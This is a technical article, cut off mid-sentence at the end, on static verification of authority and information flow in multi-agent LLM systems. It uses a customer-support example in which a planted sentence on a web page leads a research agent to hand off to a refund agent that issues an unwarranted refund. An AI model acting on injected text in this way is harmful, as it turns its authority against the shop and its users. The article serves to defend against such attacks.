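# Static verification of privilege and information flow in multi-agent delegation chains

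## Delegation between agents and what a static check claims

Static verification examines a program before it runs to prove that no run can break a stated rule. In 2026 several research groups applied this method to multi-agent systems, in which programs built around language models divide a task and pass parts of it to one another. The rules are mostly about security. For example, one agent may be able to pay out money while another reads emails and web pages from strangers. The developer wants to know before deployment whether a stranger's text can cause a payment.

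### Agents, tools and handoffs

A language model by itself only produces text. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026) defines an AI agent as a hybrid of such models and ordinary software. The software gives the model a list of tools, which are functions the model can request by name. It runs the function the model picks and adds the result to the model's next input. Retrieval tools fetch information, such as by searching or reading a file. Execution tools change something outside the model, such as by writing a file, sending an email or running a command. A privileged action is a tool call whose consequences require safeguards, such as a payment or a deletion.

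Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one step of an agent as

a_t ~ f( · | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t)

Here a_t is the action at step t, f is the language model, p is the user's request, Tr_{t−1} is the record of all earlier actions and their results, and M_t is stored memory. The sign ~ means the model draws the action from a probability distribution, so the same inputs can lead to different actions. Everything to the right of the bar can affect the draw, including the user's request and every web page that a tool has fetched so far.

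A handoff is the step in which one agent passes control, a message or a subtask to another. OpenAI's library for building agents presents a handoff to the model as a tool. In an example from OpenAI's *Handoffs* documentation page, other agents reach a refund agent by calling `transfer_to_refund_agent`. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes this from an arrangement in which a manager agent calls a specialist as a tool, receives its answer and keeps control of the conversation. The difference affects which agent replies to the user, but it matters less for security because text passes from one agent to the other either way.

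Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Agents SDK*, describes an agent in such a library as a language model configured with a system prompt (its standing instructions) and access to specific tools. Every agent in a system may therefore use the same language model, in which case their tools determine which of them can do harm. A delegation chain is the sequence of agents through which a task passes, from the user to the action that carries it out.

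### A customer-support system

A small customer-support system, adapted from the triage example in OpenAI's documentation, has three agents.

| Agent | What it reads | What it can do | Where it can hand over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage | the customer's message | sort requests | research, refund |
| Research | order records, web pages | look things up | refund |
| Refund | whatever the previous agent passes on | call `issue_refund` | nowhere |

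A single check, which frameworks call a guardrail, sits in front of the triage agent. It screens the customer's message and can stop the run. Two delegation chains lead to a payment: triage to refund, and triage to research to refund.

Suppose a customer asks where a parcel is. The message passes screening, and the triage agent hands the case to the research agent, which reads the order record and then opens the delivery company's web page. Someone has planted a sentence on that page saying that this order qualifies for a full refund and that the case should be transferred to the refund agent. If the research agent's model acts on that sentence, the refund agent receives what looks like an ordinary request from another agent and issues the refund.

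In prompt injection, an attacker places text in an agent's input so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. The injection is direct when the attacker controls part of what the user submits, and indirect when the text is in a page, document or email that the agent later reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model in a recruiter's scoring system to approve it.

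The SQL in David C's title is the standard language for querying databases. Attacks on it once worked in a similar way, with an attacker typing a command into a form field and the database executing it. Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which fixes in advance which part is the command and which part is data. David C argues that the same fix isn't available for language models. A model predicts the next token (the next fragment of text) from all the text so far, and makes no inherent distinction between instruction and data. Training a model to prioritise its instructions, or marking the data as data, lowers the success rate of attacks, but he thinks it very possible that nothing will ever reduce it to zero.

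David C prefers to treat the problem as a confused deputy, an older term for a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. In the parcel case, neither the attacker nor the research agent can call `issue_refund`, but the refund agent can, and the attacker exploits its authority through a planted sentence that reaches it in the handoff. Programmers can fix a classical confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit the damage with deterministic safeguards outside the model. He also passes on a rule of thumb, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Under this rule, the research agent should have no route to `issue_refund` once it has read the delivery company's page.

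An attacker does not need to inject an instruction. Kim and colleagues list the injection of malicious data as a separate line of attack, and their examples include false values for sensitive financial parameters. A web page that states a wrong price could raise the amount of a refund, and a filter that looks for commands would not flag the page.

### How a limit disappears between agents

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) surveys how such systems decide what an agent may do. It traces a confused deputy through a chain of agents as an illustration, not as a reported incident.

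1. A user authorises an orchestrator, the agent that plans the work and distributes it, to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The orchestrator reads a message that contains untrusted text.
3. The text asks for a side effect, such as forwarding data or starting a payment.
4. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent and does not pass on the limit that the user allowed reading only.
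5. The tool at the end of the chain receives a valid credential and carries out the request.
6. The service behind the tool confirms the identity of the caller, but nothing in the call shows that an email made the orchestrator exceed what the user had delegated.

The read-only limit was lost in the handoff to the finance agent. Until then it existed, if only in the user's sentence and the orchestrator's context. The finance agent received the task without the limit and had its own credential. Surapani and colleagues call this the transitive delegation problem: each handoff can compress, alter or drop context, so the final action can be properly authenticated yet have no connection to what the user authorised. Stronger passwords or better identity checks would not have stopped the payment, because every credential involved was genuine.

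The handoff from the research agent to the refund agent has the same weakness. If it contains only the words "refund this order", it doesn't show that the customer asked about a delivery date. One remedy is attenuation, in which each agent passes on no more rights than it has, in a form that the next agent cannot widen.

### Three questions with separate answers

A developer who wants to rule out such cases has three things to ask about the system.

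- **Screening.** Did the screening step run before the privileged action?
- **Authority.** Did each agent hold only the authority it was given?
- **Information flow.** Did untrusted data influence the action, or did secret data reach someone who should not have it?

The run with the planted sentence passes on screening because the check examined the customer's message before any agent acted. It also passes on authority if the rule is about tool lists, since only the refund agent called `issue_refund`, as the design intends. It fails on information flow because the web page entered the run after the screening step had finished and was never screened.

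Other changes to the system produce other combinations. Suppose the developer adds a nightly job that sends the refund agent a list of orders the warehouse has recorded as lost. The data come from the shop's own records and the refund agent has the authority to pay for lost orders, but the new path to `issue_refund` bypasses the screening step. Or suppose the developer once gave the research agent `issue_refund` for a test and forgot to remove it. A customer asks for a refund, the message passes screening, and the research agent reads the order record and pays the customer itself. This breaks the authority rule even though no attacker is involved. Whether the same run passes on information flow depends on whether a customer's own request counts as trusted enough to start a refund, which the shop has to decide because no analysis can.

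Information flow also covers leaks. For example, the research agent might request a URL containing the customer's home address, which the site's owner could then read in the server log. Rules about who may call `issue_refund` would not prevent this, because no refund takes place. Information-flow analyses usually label data by how trusted and how secret it is.

Surapani and colleagues separate authority from information using two graphs. One records who holds authority and who passed it to whom; the other records where content came from and where it can go. Tools appear in both. An agent needs permission to read an inbox, for example, and the inbox is also a source of hostile text. Siu and colleagues instead use four properties. Two of them, source authorization (commands come only from authenticated sources) and data isolation (information flows respect permissions), overlap with the three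 questions above. The other two, task alignment and action alignment, require that the agent pursue the authorised objective and that each action serve it. These depend on the purpose of an action, which none of the three questions covers. For example, the right agent could issue a refund after screening, using trusted data, to a customer who did not deserve one.

### Checking before the run and during it

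A runtime monitor observes a run as it happens and can block a tool call. It has access to the actual order number and amount, but only for the run in progress. A static check analyzes the program, or a delegation graph whose nodes are agents, tools and checks and whose edges show where control or data can pass. It covers every path in the graph, including paths no test has taken, but it has no access to values that exist only at run time.

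*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a static checker for such graphs and compares static checks with runtime tools case by case. If a rarely used branch bypasses a required human approval, the static check reports the branch before deployment, while a runtime tool may miss it until some input takes that branch. If the language model writes toxic text, only a runtime filter can catch it. The researchers generated ten random runs for each of 18 workflows and tested 15 policies on them. The static check found the violations of the same types that the random runs had exposed, and one more in a workflow where no human review followed the drafting of an email, on a path the random runs had happened to avoid. One extra finding, in graphs of 5 to 12 nodes that the researchers wrote themselves, is little evidence of how often ordinary testing misses such a path, but it does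 show how the miss happens.

A static check can miss a real violation or raise a false alarm by reporting one that no run could produce. If a sound analysis reports no violation, every run of the system as modelled obeys the rule. But a sound analysis can raise false alarms, because no algorithm can correctly decide every interesting property of every program, and the analysis must report any violation it cannot rule out. Suppose the support system's code disables the handoff from the research agent to the refund agent as soon as the research agent has opened a web page. The planted sentence can then no longer reach the refund agent by that route, but a checker that uses only the graph's edges, and not the conditions on them, will still report the path. Xavier and colleagues' checker treats every conditional edge as open, and they have not measured how many false alarms this causes.

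The word "sound" has two meanings in this literature. Work on agent systems generally follows the usage in program verification, where a sound tool misses no violations. Coding guidance from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University instead uses "sound" for a tool that raises no false alarms. Smaragdakis, who works on program analysis at the University of Athens, explains in a set of slides how both uses can arise. A sound verifier is a complete bug finder, so "sound" and "complete" swap meanings depending on whether the tool claims to prove safety or to find faults.

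Soundness is also rare in practice. An article in Communications of the ACM reported that its authors knew of no sound whole-program analysis for industrial-strength programs in a mainstream language, since modelling every language feature soundly usually makes the results too imprecise to use. Agent systems look more promising in that developers declare handoffs through framework constructs, and *Agentproof*'s workflows have at most a dozen nodes. But *Agentproof*'s guarantee holds only if the workflow graph is correct, and the graph still has to be extracted from ordinary source code. *AgentFlow* (2026) addresses this extraction.

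### Proofs that ask nothing of the language model

No one can yet specify what a language model will do with an arbitrary text, so the proofs cover everything that the surrounding program permits it to do. In *Agentproof*, the proof covers every edge at each branching point, so the set of paths through the graph contains every real run and many that will never occur. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), in which agents act by writing small programs, similarly represents the language model as an oracle, an arbitrary function that receives a prompt and returns a program. A type checker tests whether the program fits the permitted operations, and the system runs the program only if it passes. The theorem holds for every such oracle, including one that an attacker has written.

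This is why a static guarantee can survive prompt injection. An injected sentence changes which permitted step the language model takes, and the proof already covers every permitted step. Siu and colleagues point out that nobody can directly observe which of its inputs an agent was following when it acted. A cautious flow analysis handles this gap in the same way, by assuming that everything the model has read may have influenced everything it does afterwards.

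The guarantee covers only the system as described. If the program can create a new handoff while it runs, or if a tool listed as read-only also writes, the proof does not apply to the running system. Xavier and colleagues therefore require a new check whenever a graph changes during execution.

For the support system, a checker of this kind must allow for a run in which the research agent reads a hostile page and hands over to the refund agent, even if the language model is unlikely to be manipulated by the page. The checker will confirm that the customer's message is screened before every refund, and it will reject the claim that no web page can influence a refund. Removing the handoff from research to refund would change the second result, but using a better language model would not.

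## Recovering the delegation graph from source code

A static check needs a delegation graph, which developers seldom write down. An extraction tool has to infer it from their Python and configuration files by working out which agents exist, what each can call and where each can hand over work.

### Why a call graph misses handoffs

Program analysis usually starts from a call graph, which has a node for each function and an edge wherever one function may call another. With OpenAI's library, a developer would declare the support system roughly like this:

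```python
refund = Agent(name="Refund", tools=[issue_refund])
research = Agent(name="Research", tools=[read_order, open_page],
                 handoffs=[refund])
triage = Agent(name="Triage", handoffs=[research, refund])
```

When Python runs these lines, it builds three objects and stores some lists in them. No function of the research agent calls a function of the refund agent. The handoff happens later, inside the library, when the model outputs a transfer request containing a name, and a general-purpose loop looks up the name and starts that agent. Every agent uses the same loop, so a call-graph edge to it doesn't show which agents can hand over to which others.

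*AgentFlow*, which describes a static analyser from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and Macquarie University, uses a similar program as an example. A research agent with a web search tool can hand over to an operations agent that sends email. The email tool has the setting `require_approval="always"`, and the two agents share a session object that stores their conversation in a database. The tool list, handoff, approval rule and shared memory do not appear as ordinary calls between the parts they connect. The shared memory is easy to overlook because text that one agent saves there can reach the other without a handoff message.

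Other frameworks express the same things differently. LangGraph programs declare nodes and edges of a state graph, and CrewAI programs declare agents, tasks and crews. In many frameworks, a decorator such as `@function_tool` on the line above an ordinary function registers it as a tool. An extractor needs separate rules for each framework. Xavier and colleagues wrote rules for LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. AgentFlow has rules for 143 constructs in five frameworks, 48 of them in OpenAI's library and 15 in CrewAI.

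### AgentFlow's dependency graph

AgentFlow turns a program into an Agent Dependency Graph. The graph has three types of edge and six types of node: agents, prompts, models, tools and other callable functions, memory, and control policies such as approvals and guardrails.

| Edge | What it records | Examples in the support system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Component | what the program assembles an agent from, and where a policy attaches | refund with `issue_refund`; screening with triage |
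| Control flow | where execution can go next | triage to research; research to refund |
| Data flow | where text can travel | `open_page` back to research; research to refund |

The first extraction pass recognises framework constructs and translates them into uniform facts, such as `Transfer(Research, Refund)`. It must also resolve aliases by tracing a name such as `refund` in a handoff list back to the line that defined the agent. AgentFlow next builds the edges inside each agent, then the edges between agents. If one agent writes to a memory object and another reads from it, the graph contains a data path from the first agent through the memory object to the second.

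Control edges come from triples (a, g, t), in which execution may pass from agent a to target t under policy g. A transfer becomes the edge a → t if it has no policy, and the path a → g → t, with no direct edge from a to t, if it has one. The graph includes every transfer that AgentFlow recovers.

For the support system, the control graph looks like this:

```
customer's message
        |
   [screening]
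        |
        v
     triage -----------> refund -----> issue_refund
        |                   ^
        v                   |
     research --------------+
      |     |
      v     v
read_order  open_page  <. . .  web page
```

Data flows along the same arrows and also back from each tool to the agent that called it. In the parcel case, the planted sentence flows back from `open_page` to the research agent, then through the handoff to the refund agent, and finally into the call to `issue_refund`.

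AgentFlow's triples always start at an agent, so they can't show that the screening check runs before triage, the first agent. The definition covers the check only through a component edge, which records that the check belongs to triage but not that it comes first. To reason about order, a checker has to add a starting node and place the check between that node and triage, as the drawing does.

### Finding a path from a prompt to a tool

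AgentFlow searches this graph for places where text in a prompt could influence a sensitive tool call. It reports a triple of prompt p, agent a and tool c when

p ⇝_data a,  a ⇝_ctrl c,  and (a, c) ∈ E_arg

The first condition requires a chain of data edges, of any length, from the prompt to the agent, and the second requires a chain of control edges from the agent to the tool. E_arg is the set of edges along which an agent supplies a tool's arguments, so the third condition requires that the agent itself can supply the arguments of the call.

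Let p be the triage agent's prompt, which contains the customer's message, let a be the refund agent, and let c be `issue_refund`. The search reports this path because all three conditions hold. The message can travel from the triage agent to the refund agent, and the refund agent can call the tool and choose the order number and the amount. But the shop also wants refunds to work this way, so someone has to review the reported path and decide whether it is acceptable.

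A control chain may run through an approval node, so the query as written also reports calls that a human must confirm, and a clean result would cover those calls too. The query starts only from prompts and instructions, so a clean result would not cover the planted sentence, which arrives as a tool result. The graph contains the edges from tools back to agents, so an analyst could start the same search at `open_page` and find the route to `issue_refund`.

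AgentFlow's developers ran the search on 5,399 Python projects from GitHub: 3,823 built on LangChain or LangGraph, 947 on CrewAI, 442 on OpenAI's library, 146 on LlamaIndex and 41 on Semantic Kernel. It reported 4,357 paths in 238 projects (4.4% of the total). The paper's abstract presents the 238 as risks uncovered in real programs, but nobody confirmed them all by hand. Two authors read the code behind 100 sampled reports and judged 73 to be real vulnerabilities. This rate applies to reports, and a single project can produce many, so we can't infer from it how many of the 238 projects are vulnerable.

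In 25 of the 27 wrong reports, the extractor recovered a real path, but the tool at its end was less harmful than its label implied. Thirteen of these tools only read local files, seven ran read-only database queries, and five were restricted calculators.

The search flagged 14% of the projects that use OpenAI's library (63 of 442) but 1% of the CrewAI projects (10 of 947). CrewAI programs may be safer, or AgentFlow may recover less of them because it has rules for few CrewAI constructs.

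On a sample of 60 projects, AgentFlow recovered a median of 17 nodes and 28 edges per project. Two earlier tools recovered much less. Agent-Wiz had a median of 4 nodes and a median of zero edges. Agentic Radar failed on 29 of the projects, and its medians were 2.5 and 2. These figures only count what each tool produced, so a larger graph could still contain wrong edges.

### Configurations that hold half the program

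Many projects describe their agents partly in YAML, a text format for settings, so an extractor that reads only these files recovers an incomplete system. Liu (2026) measured the extent of this incompleteness in *λ_A*. The paper translates each configuration into an expression in λ_A, a typed lambda calculus, which is a minimal formal notation for functions where every expression has a type stating what it takes in and gives back. A call to a language model becomes an oracle, a choice between routes becomes a case expression, and the loop in which an agent thinks and calls tools becomes fix_n, a recursion that may unfold at most n times.

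Liu used the proof assistant Coq, which checks each step of a proof mechanically, to prove that a well-typed expression either yields a value of its declared type or fails at an explicit check. Liu also proved that fix_n stops after at most n rounds, provided every model call and tool call returns.

Liu also derived a lint tool from the calculus. It checks configurations, without running them, for faults such as an empty system prompt, a missing model, or a loop with no tool to end it. Of 835 configurations from GitHub, 786 (94.1%) were structurally incomplete, meaning that the YAML alone did not form a complete expression. Liu stresses that these agents are not necessarily broken, because frameworks routinely fill the gaps from Python code or built-in defaults. CrewAI, which accounts for 441 of the configurations, is designed to have developers define tools in Python.

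To estimate how many findings were real, Liu sampled 50 errors from the other frameworks and searched the repositories for the missing fields. In 27 cases the field was missing everywhere. In the other 23, Python code or an environment variable supplied it. The lint tool's precision, the share of its findings that are correct, was 54% on configuration alone. The paper's claim that 46% of production configurations split their meaning between YAML and Python comes from the same 23 cases. That figure is a weak guide to configurations in general because the sample was small and included only flagged errors.

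When Liu added an analysis of the Python code, precision on the 50 cases rose to 96%, with one false alarm left. Precision reached 100% on a larger sample of 175, but that figure is less reliable because Liu judged correctness for the CrewAI files from general knowledge of the framework, without inspecting each file.

The paper also has a mechanically checked proof of lint soundness, the theorem that every configuration flagged with an error has a real defect. "Sound" here means free of false alarms. Yet 23 of the 50 sampled errors were false alarms, because the proof covers only the expression that Liu's translator builds from the YAML, and that expression lacked whatever the developer had written in Python.

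λ_A also limits security analysis because it gives every model call the type Str → Str, from string to string. A customer's message, a planted web page and a warehouse record are all of type Str, so the calculus accepts a pipeline from research to refund regardless of where the text came from. The types also don't distinguish a tool that pays out money from one that looks up an order. Liu sketches effect types that would track model calls, tool calls and changes to memory, but leaves them to future work. For now, type safety in λ_A shows that the parts fit together but doesn't cover trust or privilege. The translation also omits Python interfaces such as LangGraph's `add_edge`, which developers use to declare the edges a delegation graph needs.

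### What a tool node can do

Most of AgentFlow's false alarms came from wrong assumptions about tools, and its developers note that the graph does not replace analysis of a tool's code. Tool descriptions, which the model reads to decide whether to call a tool, are an imperfect substitute for that analysis. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which 10% to 13% of descriptions diverged from the code.

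A group at Brown University derives the effects from the code instead. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, use the example of a tool whose description promises to write some content to a file. The code does that, and it also sends the length of the content to a metrics service. Their analyser starts at the tool's entry point and follows the data through all the code it can reach. Annotations on library functions mark which ones write to a file or to the network, and the analyser collects every such call into a synopsis:

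```
input(path)    -> effect(fs:write)
input(content) -> effect(fs:write)
input(content) -> effect(net:write)
```

The last line exposes the undisclosed metrics. In the support system, a synopsis of `open_page` would contain the line `input(url) -> effect(net:write)`. A developer who had classified `open_page` as a harmless lookup would see from this line that requested URLs can leak data.

A synopsis can show that a tool writes files but not which ones, because the path is known only at run time. Adam and colleagues compared several protections on three tasks, each with a harmless and a harmful version. Decisions based on synopses alone blocked all three harmful versions, but also one harmless version in which the user had asked for the file changes. The researchers therefore add small sandboxes inside the tool that check the actual path or address during the run. The analyser verifies that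 the developer has placed these sandboxes wherever an effect occurs. Their prototype handles tools written in Rust. They expect Python to be considerably harder to analyse soundly, which matters because so many agents use it. When a tool calls the shell, a database or a web service, the analysis cannot follow the call and has to assume the worst case.

The operator of a remote tool server can send a synopsis along with the tool, but the client has no reason to believe that the server runs the code the operator analysed. Adam and colleagues would require remote attestation, in which trusted hardware on the server certifies which program it has loaded. Without attestation, a cautious graph should give the remote tool every effect that its data and credentials would permit, and label whatever it returns as text from an outsider. Santra and colleagues exclude remote components from their analysis,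 and they mark local code they cannot resolve as unknown rather than safe.

Tools can also have effects in combination that none has alone. In one of Santra and colleagues' examples, a news tool stores its access token in a shared dictionary, and a second tool posts the whole dictionary to a preferences server. Each tool is reasonable on its own, but together they send the token to a server that never needed it. Their system connects the two through the shared dictionary. It uses fixed rules for most decisions and a language model for the rest. The model may raise a channel's secrecy label but never lower it, so its mistakes can add warnings but cannot cancel those the rules produced. A channel that both the rules and the model overlook is still missed. On 24 agents that the researchers annotated by hand, the system recovered the tools' properties with an average score of 98.3% on a measure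 that combines precision and recall (the share of true cases found). They ran it on 43 agents in total, only nine of which were multi-agent systems.

*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) takes a more conventional approach and scans Python code and deployment files for known kinds of vulnerability. The scanner recognises 12 ways of declaring a tool and checks whether a tool's arguments can reach a dangerous operation, such as running a string as code. It also searches for exposed passwords and for over-broad permissions in configuration files. On a benchmark of 22 samples with 42 annotated vulnerabilities, it found 40 and raised 6 false alarms. The general-purpose scanners Semgrep and Bandit found 10 and 11 respectively, with no false alarms.

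Zhang and colleagues built the benchmark themselves, and about half of its entries are exposed credentials or faulty configurations, for which the general scanners have few rules or none. The comparison therefore shows the value of rules written for agents more than any advance in tracing data. Agent Audit traces data only within a single function. If `issue_refund` passed its arguments to a helper function and the helper ran them as a command, Agent Audit would stop tracing them at the call. It also doesn't trace text across handoffs.

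### One missed edge and one spurious edge

Each of these tools can miss an edge that exists or report one that doesn't, and these errors have very unequal consequences for a proof.

Let E be the set of transitions that the running program can make and E′ the set of edges that the extractor found. If E ⊆ E′, every path that a run can take is also in the extracted graph. So if a checker finds no path from `open_page` to `issue_refund` in the graph, no run contains one. If the extractor misses even one edge, a run could contain such a path without the checker finding it.

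Suppose the developer of the support system replaces the declared handoff from research to refund with custom code. A function called `escalate` puts the case in a queue, and another function takes it out and starts the refund agent. An extractor that recognises only framework constructs may find neither step. If it misses both, the checker starts from `open_page`, reaches only the research agent and its two tools, and reports that no web page can influence a refund. The checker's algorithm works correctly, but the extracted graph lacks the handoff through which the planted sentence still triggers the refund.

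Now suppose the developer has removed the handoff but the extractor still reports it, perhaps because it misread a list. The checker finds a path and does not certify the system. Someone spends an hour discovering that the path cannot occur, but no unsafe system has passed. The same asymmetry holds when checking that screening precedes every refund. An extra edge can only add a false route around screening, but if the extractor misses a nightly job that bypasses screening, the checker misses a real route.

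The opposite rule applies to checks and approvals. In AgentFlow's graph, a policy g on a transfer replaces the edge a → t with a → g → t. If the extractor attaches an approval that the program does not enforce, the real direct transfer is missing and a proof based on the graph can be false. The analyser in *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) links a visible safeguard to an operation with an edge named `may_guard`, which records that the safeguard exists but not that it works.

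Measuring how often extractors miss edges is hard because it requires knowing the correct graph. AgentFlow's developers inspected 100 agents that had privileged tools but no AgentFlow report, and found 9 real risks that it had missed. The causes of these misses included tools bound at run time, hand-written command wrappers and hand-written orchestration much like the `escalate` function. AgentFlow deliberately over-approximates the constructs it recognises, but it adds nothing to the graph for other constructs.

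Cui's figures show a similar gap on a larger scale. The analyser listed 23,866 security-sensitive operations in 67 repositories and recovered a dependency on some input for 41.15% of them. The rest include both operations that no agent's input can reach and operations whose connection to an input the analyser missed, and the count does not separate the two. Treating them all as unreachable would be dangerous because a verifier could then miss real flows.

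An extractor meant for proofs should therefore include every edge it cannot rule out. If it cannot resolve a handoff target, it can draw an edge to every agent, and if it cannot resolve a tool list, it can connect the agent to every tool. In the support system this adds at most a few false alarms. But AgentFlow's median graph over the whole corpus has 208 nodes, and its largest has 3,370 nodes and 17,678 edges, so a handful of unresolved targets could leave a reviewer with too many paths that no run would take. Agents that a program creates during a run are even harder to handle, since the source may contain no declaration to connect. Developers can avoid much of this imprecision by declaring handoffs and tools in fixed lists through the framework's own constructs.

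## Proving that screening comes before every privileged action

If the extractor has recovered every edge of the support system's delegation graph, the shop can check whether any run reaches `issue_refund` without passing the screening step. In graph theory, this means checking whether the screening node dominates `issue_refund`, that is, whether every path from the start to `issue_refund` passes through the screening node.

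### Deleting the screening node

To check whether screening comes before every call to the tool, the checker deletes the screening node and its edges, then tests whether the start still connects to the tool. It can't list every path because there may be infinitely many. The research agent, for example, can look up an order, read the result and repeat this any number of times.

1. Mark the start.
2. Mark every node that an edge from a marked node leads to, and repeat until nothing new turns up.
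3. If `issue_refund` has no mark, the screening node dominates it. If it has one, the edges that led to it form a path that avoids screening.

Deleting the screening node removes only the paths that pass through it, so any path to the tool that avoids screening remains, and the search finds it. Conversely, every path in the reduced graph also exists in the full graph and avoids the screening node. The search handles each node and edge at most once, so it runs in linear time, O(|V| + |E|), for |V| nodes and |E| edges.

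In the support system, the only edge out of the start leads to the screening node. Once that node is deleted, the search cannot go past the start, so screening comes before every refund. If the developer adds the nightly job that sends lost orders straight to the refund agent, the graph gains the path start → nightly job → refund → `issue_refund`. The search then reaches the tool, and the checker can print that path.

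Some systems have several screening nodes. Suppose the shop takes messages through a web form and by email and screens each separately. Neither screen dominates `issue_refund`, since a customer can use the other channel, but every path passes through one of them. The checker therefore deletes both nodes before it searches.

A developer who is still deciding where to put a check may want all the dominators at once. They form a tree in which A dominates B exactly when A is an ancestor of B. For the support system it looks like this:

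```
start
 └─ screening
     └─ triage
         ├─ research
         │   ├─ read_order
         │   └─ open_page
         └─ refund
             └─ issue_refund
```

The research agent is not an ancestor of `issue_refund` in the dominator tree, because the triage agent can hand over to the refund agent directly. A check on the research agent would therefore miss some refunds, while a check on the refund agent would cover them all. Lengauer and Tarjan found a practical algorithm that computes the whole tree in almost linear time. Linear time was harder to achieve, and *Linear-Time Pointer-Machine Algorithms for Path-Evaluation Problems on Trees and Graphs* describes two proposed linear-time algorithms whose analysis other researchers had to correct.

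### Text that arrives after the screen

The parcel case passes the deletion test because the planted sentence entered the run after the screening step. Ruling this case out requires a stronger rule, the freshness rule, under which the run must have read no untrusted text since the last screen whenever a privileged action happens. The weaker ordering rule requires only that some screen ran earlier.

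A finite automaton can express the freshness rule. It has a fixed set of states and moves between them as events occur.

| Current state | Screen | Untrusted read | Privileged action | Any other event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dirty (start) | clean | dirty | **error** | dirty |
| clean | clean | dirty | clean | clean |
| error | error | error | error | error |

The automaton starts in the dirty state because the customer's message is untrusted text. A run that never passes a screen therefore reaches the error state at its first privileged action, so any system that satisfies the freshness rule also satisfies the ordering rule.

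Someone has to decide which event each node produces. Here the screening node produces a screen, `open_page` produces an untrusted read, and `issue_refund` produces a privileged action. `read_order` is harder to classify. Its records come from the shop's own database, but if they include a delivery note typed by the customer, `read_order` should count as an untrusted read because the note is an outsider's text. The rest of this example assumes that the records contain only the shop's own data.

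### Searching the graph and the automaton together

The checker now has to find out whether any path through the graph drives the automaton into error. It builds a second graph, called the product, in which each node is a pair (v, q). Here v is a position in the delegation graph and q is the state of the automaton after the event at v. For every edge from v to u in the delegation graph, the product has an edge

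(v, q) → (u, δ(q, σ(u)))

where σ(u) is the event that u produces and δ is the transition table above. An ordinary search from the pair (start, dirty) then finds every pair that some path can reach. If one of them contains error, the path that led there is a counterexample.

For this search, the graph needs an edge from each tool back to the agent that called it. The control edges drawn earlier for the support system run only from agent to tool. With those alone, `open_page` would have no outgoing edges, so the checker would never follow the web page's text back to the research agent and on to a refund.

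With the return edges in place, the search finds this path:

| Node | Event | State afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| start | none | dirty |
| screening | screen | clean |
| triage | other | clean |
| research | other | clean |
| `open_page` | untrusted read | dirty |
| research | other | dirty |
| refund | other | dirty |
| `issue_refund` | privileged action | **error** |

The delegation graph has a single node for the research agent, but the product has two pairs, (research, clean) before the agent reads the page and (research, dirty) after. Only the dirty pair leads to the error. The direct chain from triage to refund stays clean and produces no error.

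The product has at most |V| · |Q| nodes, where |Q| is the number of automaton states. The support system has eight nodes and the automaton has three states, so there are 24 possible pairs, of which the search reaches 13. Because the number of pairs is finite, the search ends even though the research agent could open pages forever. For a fixed automaton, the running time is still linear in the size of the delegation graph. For AgentFlow's largest graph, the three-state automaton would give about 10,000 pairs and 53,000 edges, which a computer can search quickly.

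The freshness rule is simple, so a deletion test can also decide it. The checker deletes every screening node and searches from the start and from every untrusted read that a run can reach. In the support system, a search from `open_page` goes through the research and refund agents to `issue_refund`, so the rule fails. The automaton is more useful for rules that depend on more of the run's history, such as one that requires a draft, then a review, then a second signature.

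Security researchers used this construction long before language models. In *MOPS*, Chen and Wagner (2002) applied it to Unix programs, with rules such as requiring a process with full system privileges to give them up before starting another program. In their example, a function that should drop the privileges returns early if it cannot look up the user's name, so the next program starts with full control of the machine. A tester could easily miss this because the program is safe when the lookup succeeds.

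As with an extracted graph, the result is sound only if the model allows every sequence of events that the real program can produce. Chen and Wagner add a stack to their model to record where each function call must return. A delegation model needs a stack when one agent calls another as a tool, because control must return to the caller, but not for a handoff, where control stays with the new agent. Suppose the triage agent and the refund agent can both call the research agent. A plain graph would have return edges from research to both of them, so it would include a path on which triage asks the question and refund receives the answer. No real run follows that path, so it can cause a false alarm.

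### Adding a second screen

To repair the flaw shown by the counterexample, the developer puts a new screening node on the handoff from research to refund and runs the check again. The research agent still becomes dirty when it opens the page, but the only path from there to the refund agent now goes through the new node. The search reaches 11 pairs, none of which contains error, so the freshness rule holds.

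A screen between `open_page` and the research agent would also satisfy the rule, and it would check the planted sentence before any agent reads it. If the screen is on the handoff instead, the research agent still reads the sentence and may act on it in other ways, for example by requesting a URL that contains the customer's address. However, screening the tool's output requires a check for every page, including the many that never lead to a refund.

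The automaton keeps one state for the entire run, so moving from dirty to clean is sound only if the new screen covers everything the run has read since the previous screen. Suppose the screen reads the handoff message, but the two agents also share a stored conversation that contains the full text of the web page. The product search reports success, even though the refund agent still receives the planted sentence through the stored conversation. The developer must either screen the stored conversation as well or stop counting the check on the handoff message as a screen.

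Parallel agents cause a different problem. Suppose the triage agent starts two branches at once, one that screens the message and pays a refund, and one that opens web pages and saves notes to a shared memory. The first branch could screen the message, the second could open a page, and the first could then pay the refund. This breaks the freshness rule, but no single path through the graph contains all three events, so a search that follows one path at a time misses the violation. Xavier and colleagues include parallel edges in Agentproof's graphs, but their soundness theorem defines a run as a single path. A checker for parallel branches would have to track the positions of both branches together, which makes the product much larger.

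### Stating the rules as formulas

Writing an automaton by hand for every rule is tedious, so many checkers accept formulas in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) uses one such logic to check the plans of CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defence against prompt injection. In CaMeL, one language model turns the user's request into a plan written in restricted Python, and a second model, which has no tools, extracts data from untrusted text. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a finite graph and passes it to an existing model checker before any tool runs.

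Two of their patterns, with the support system's names filled in, are

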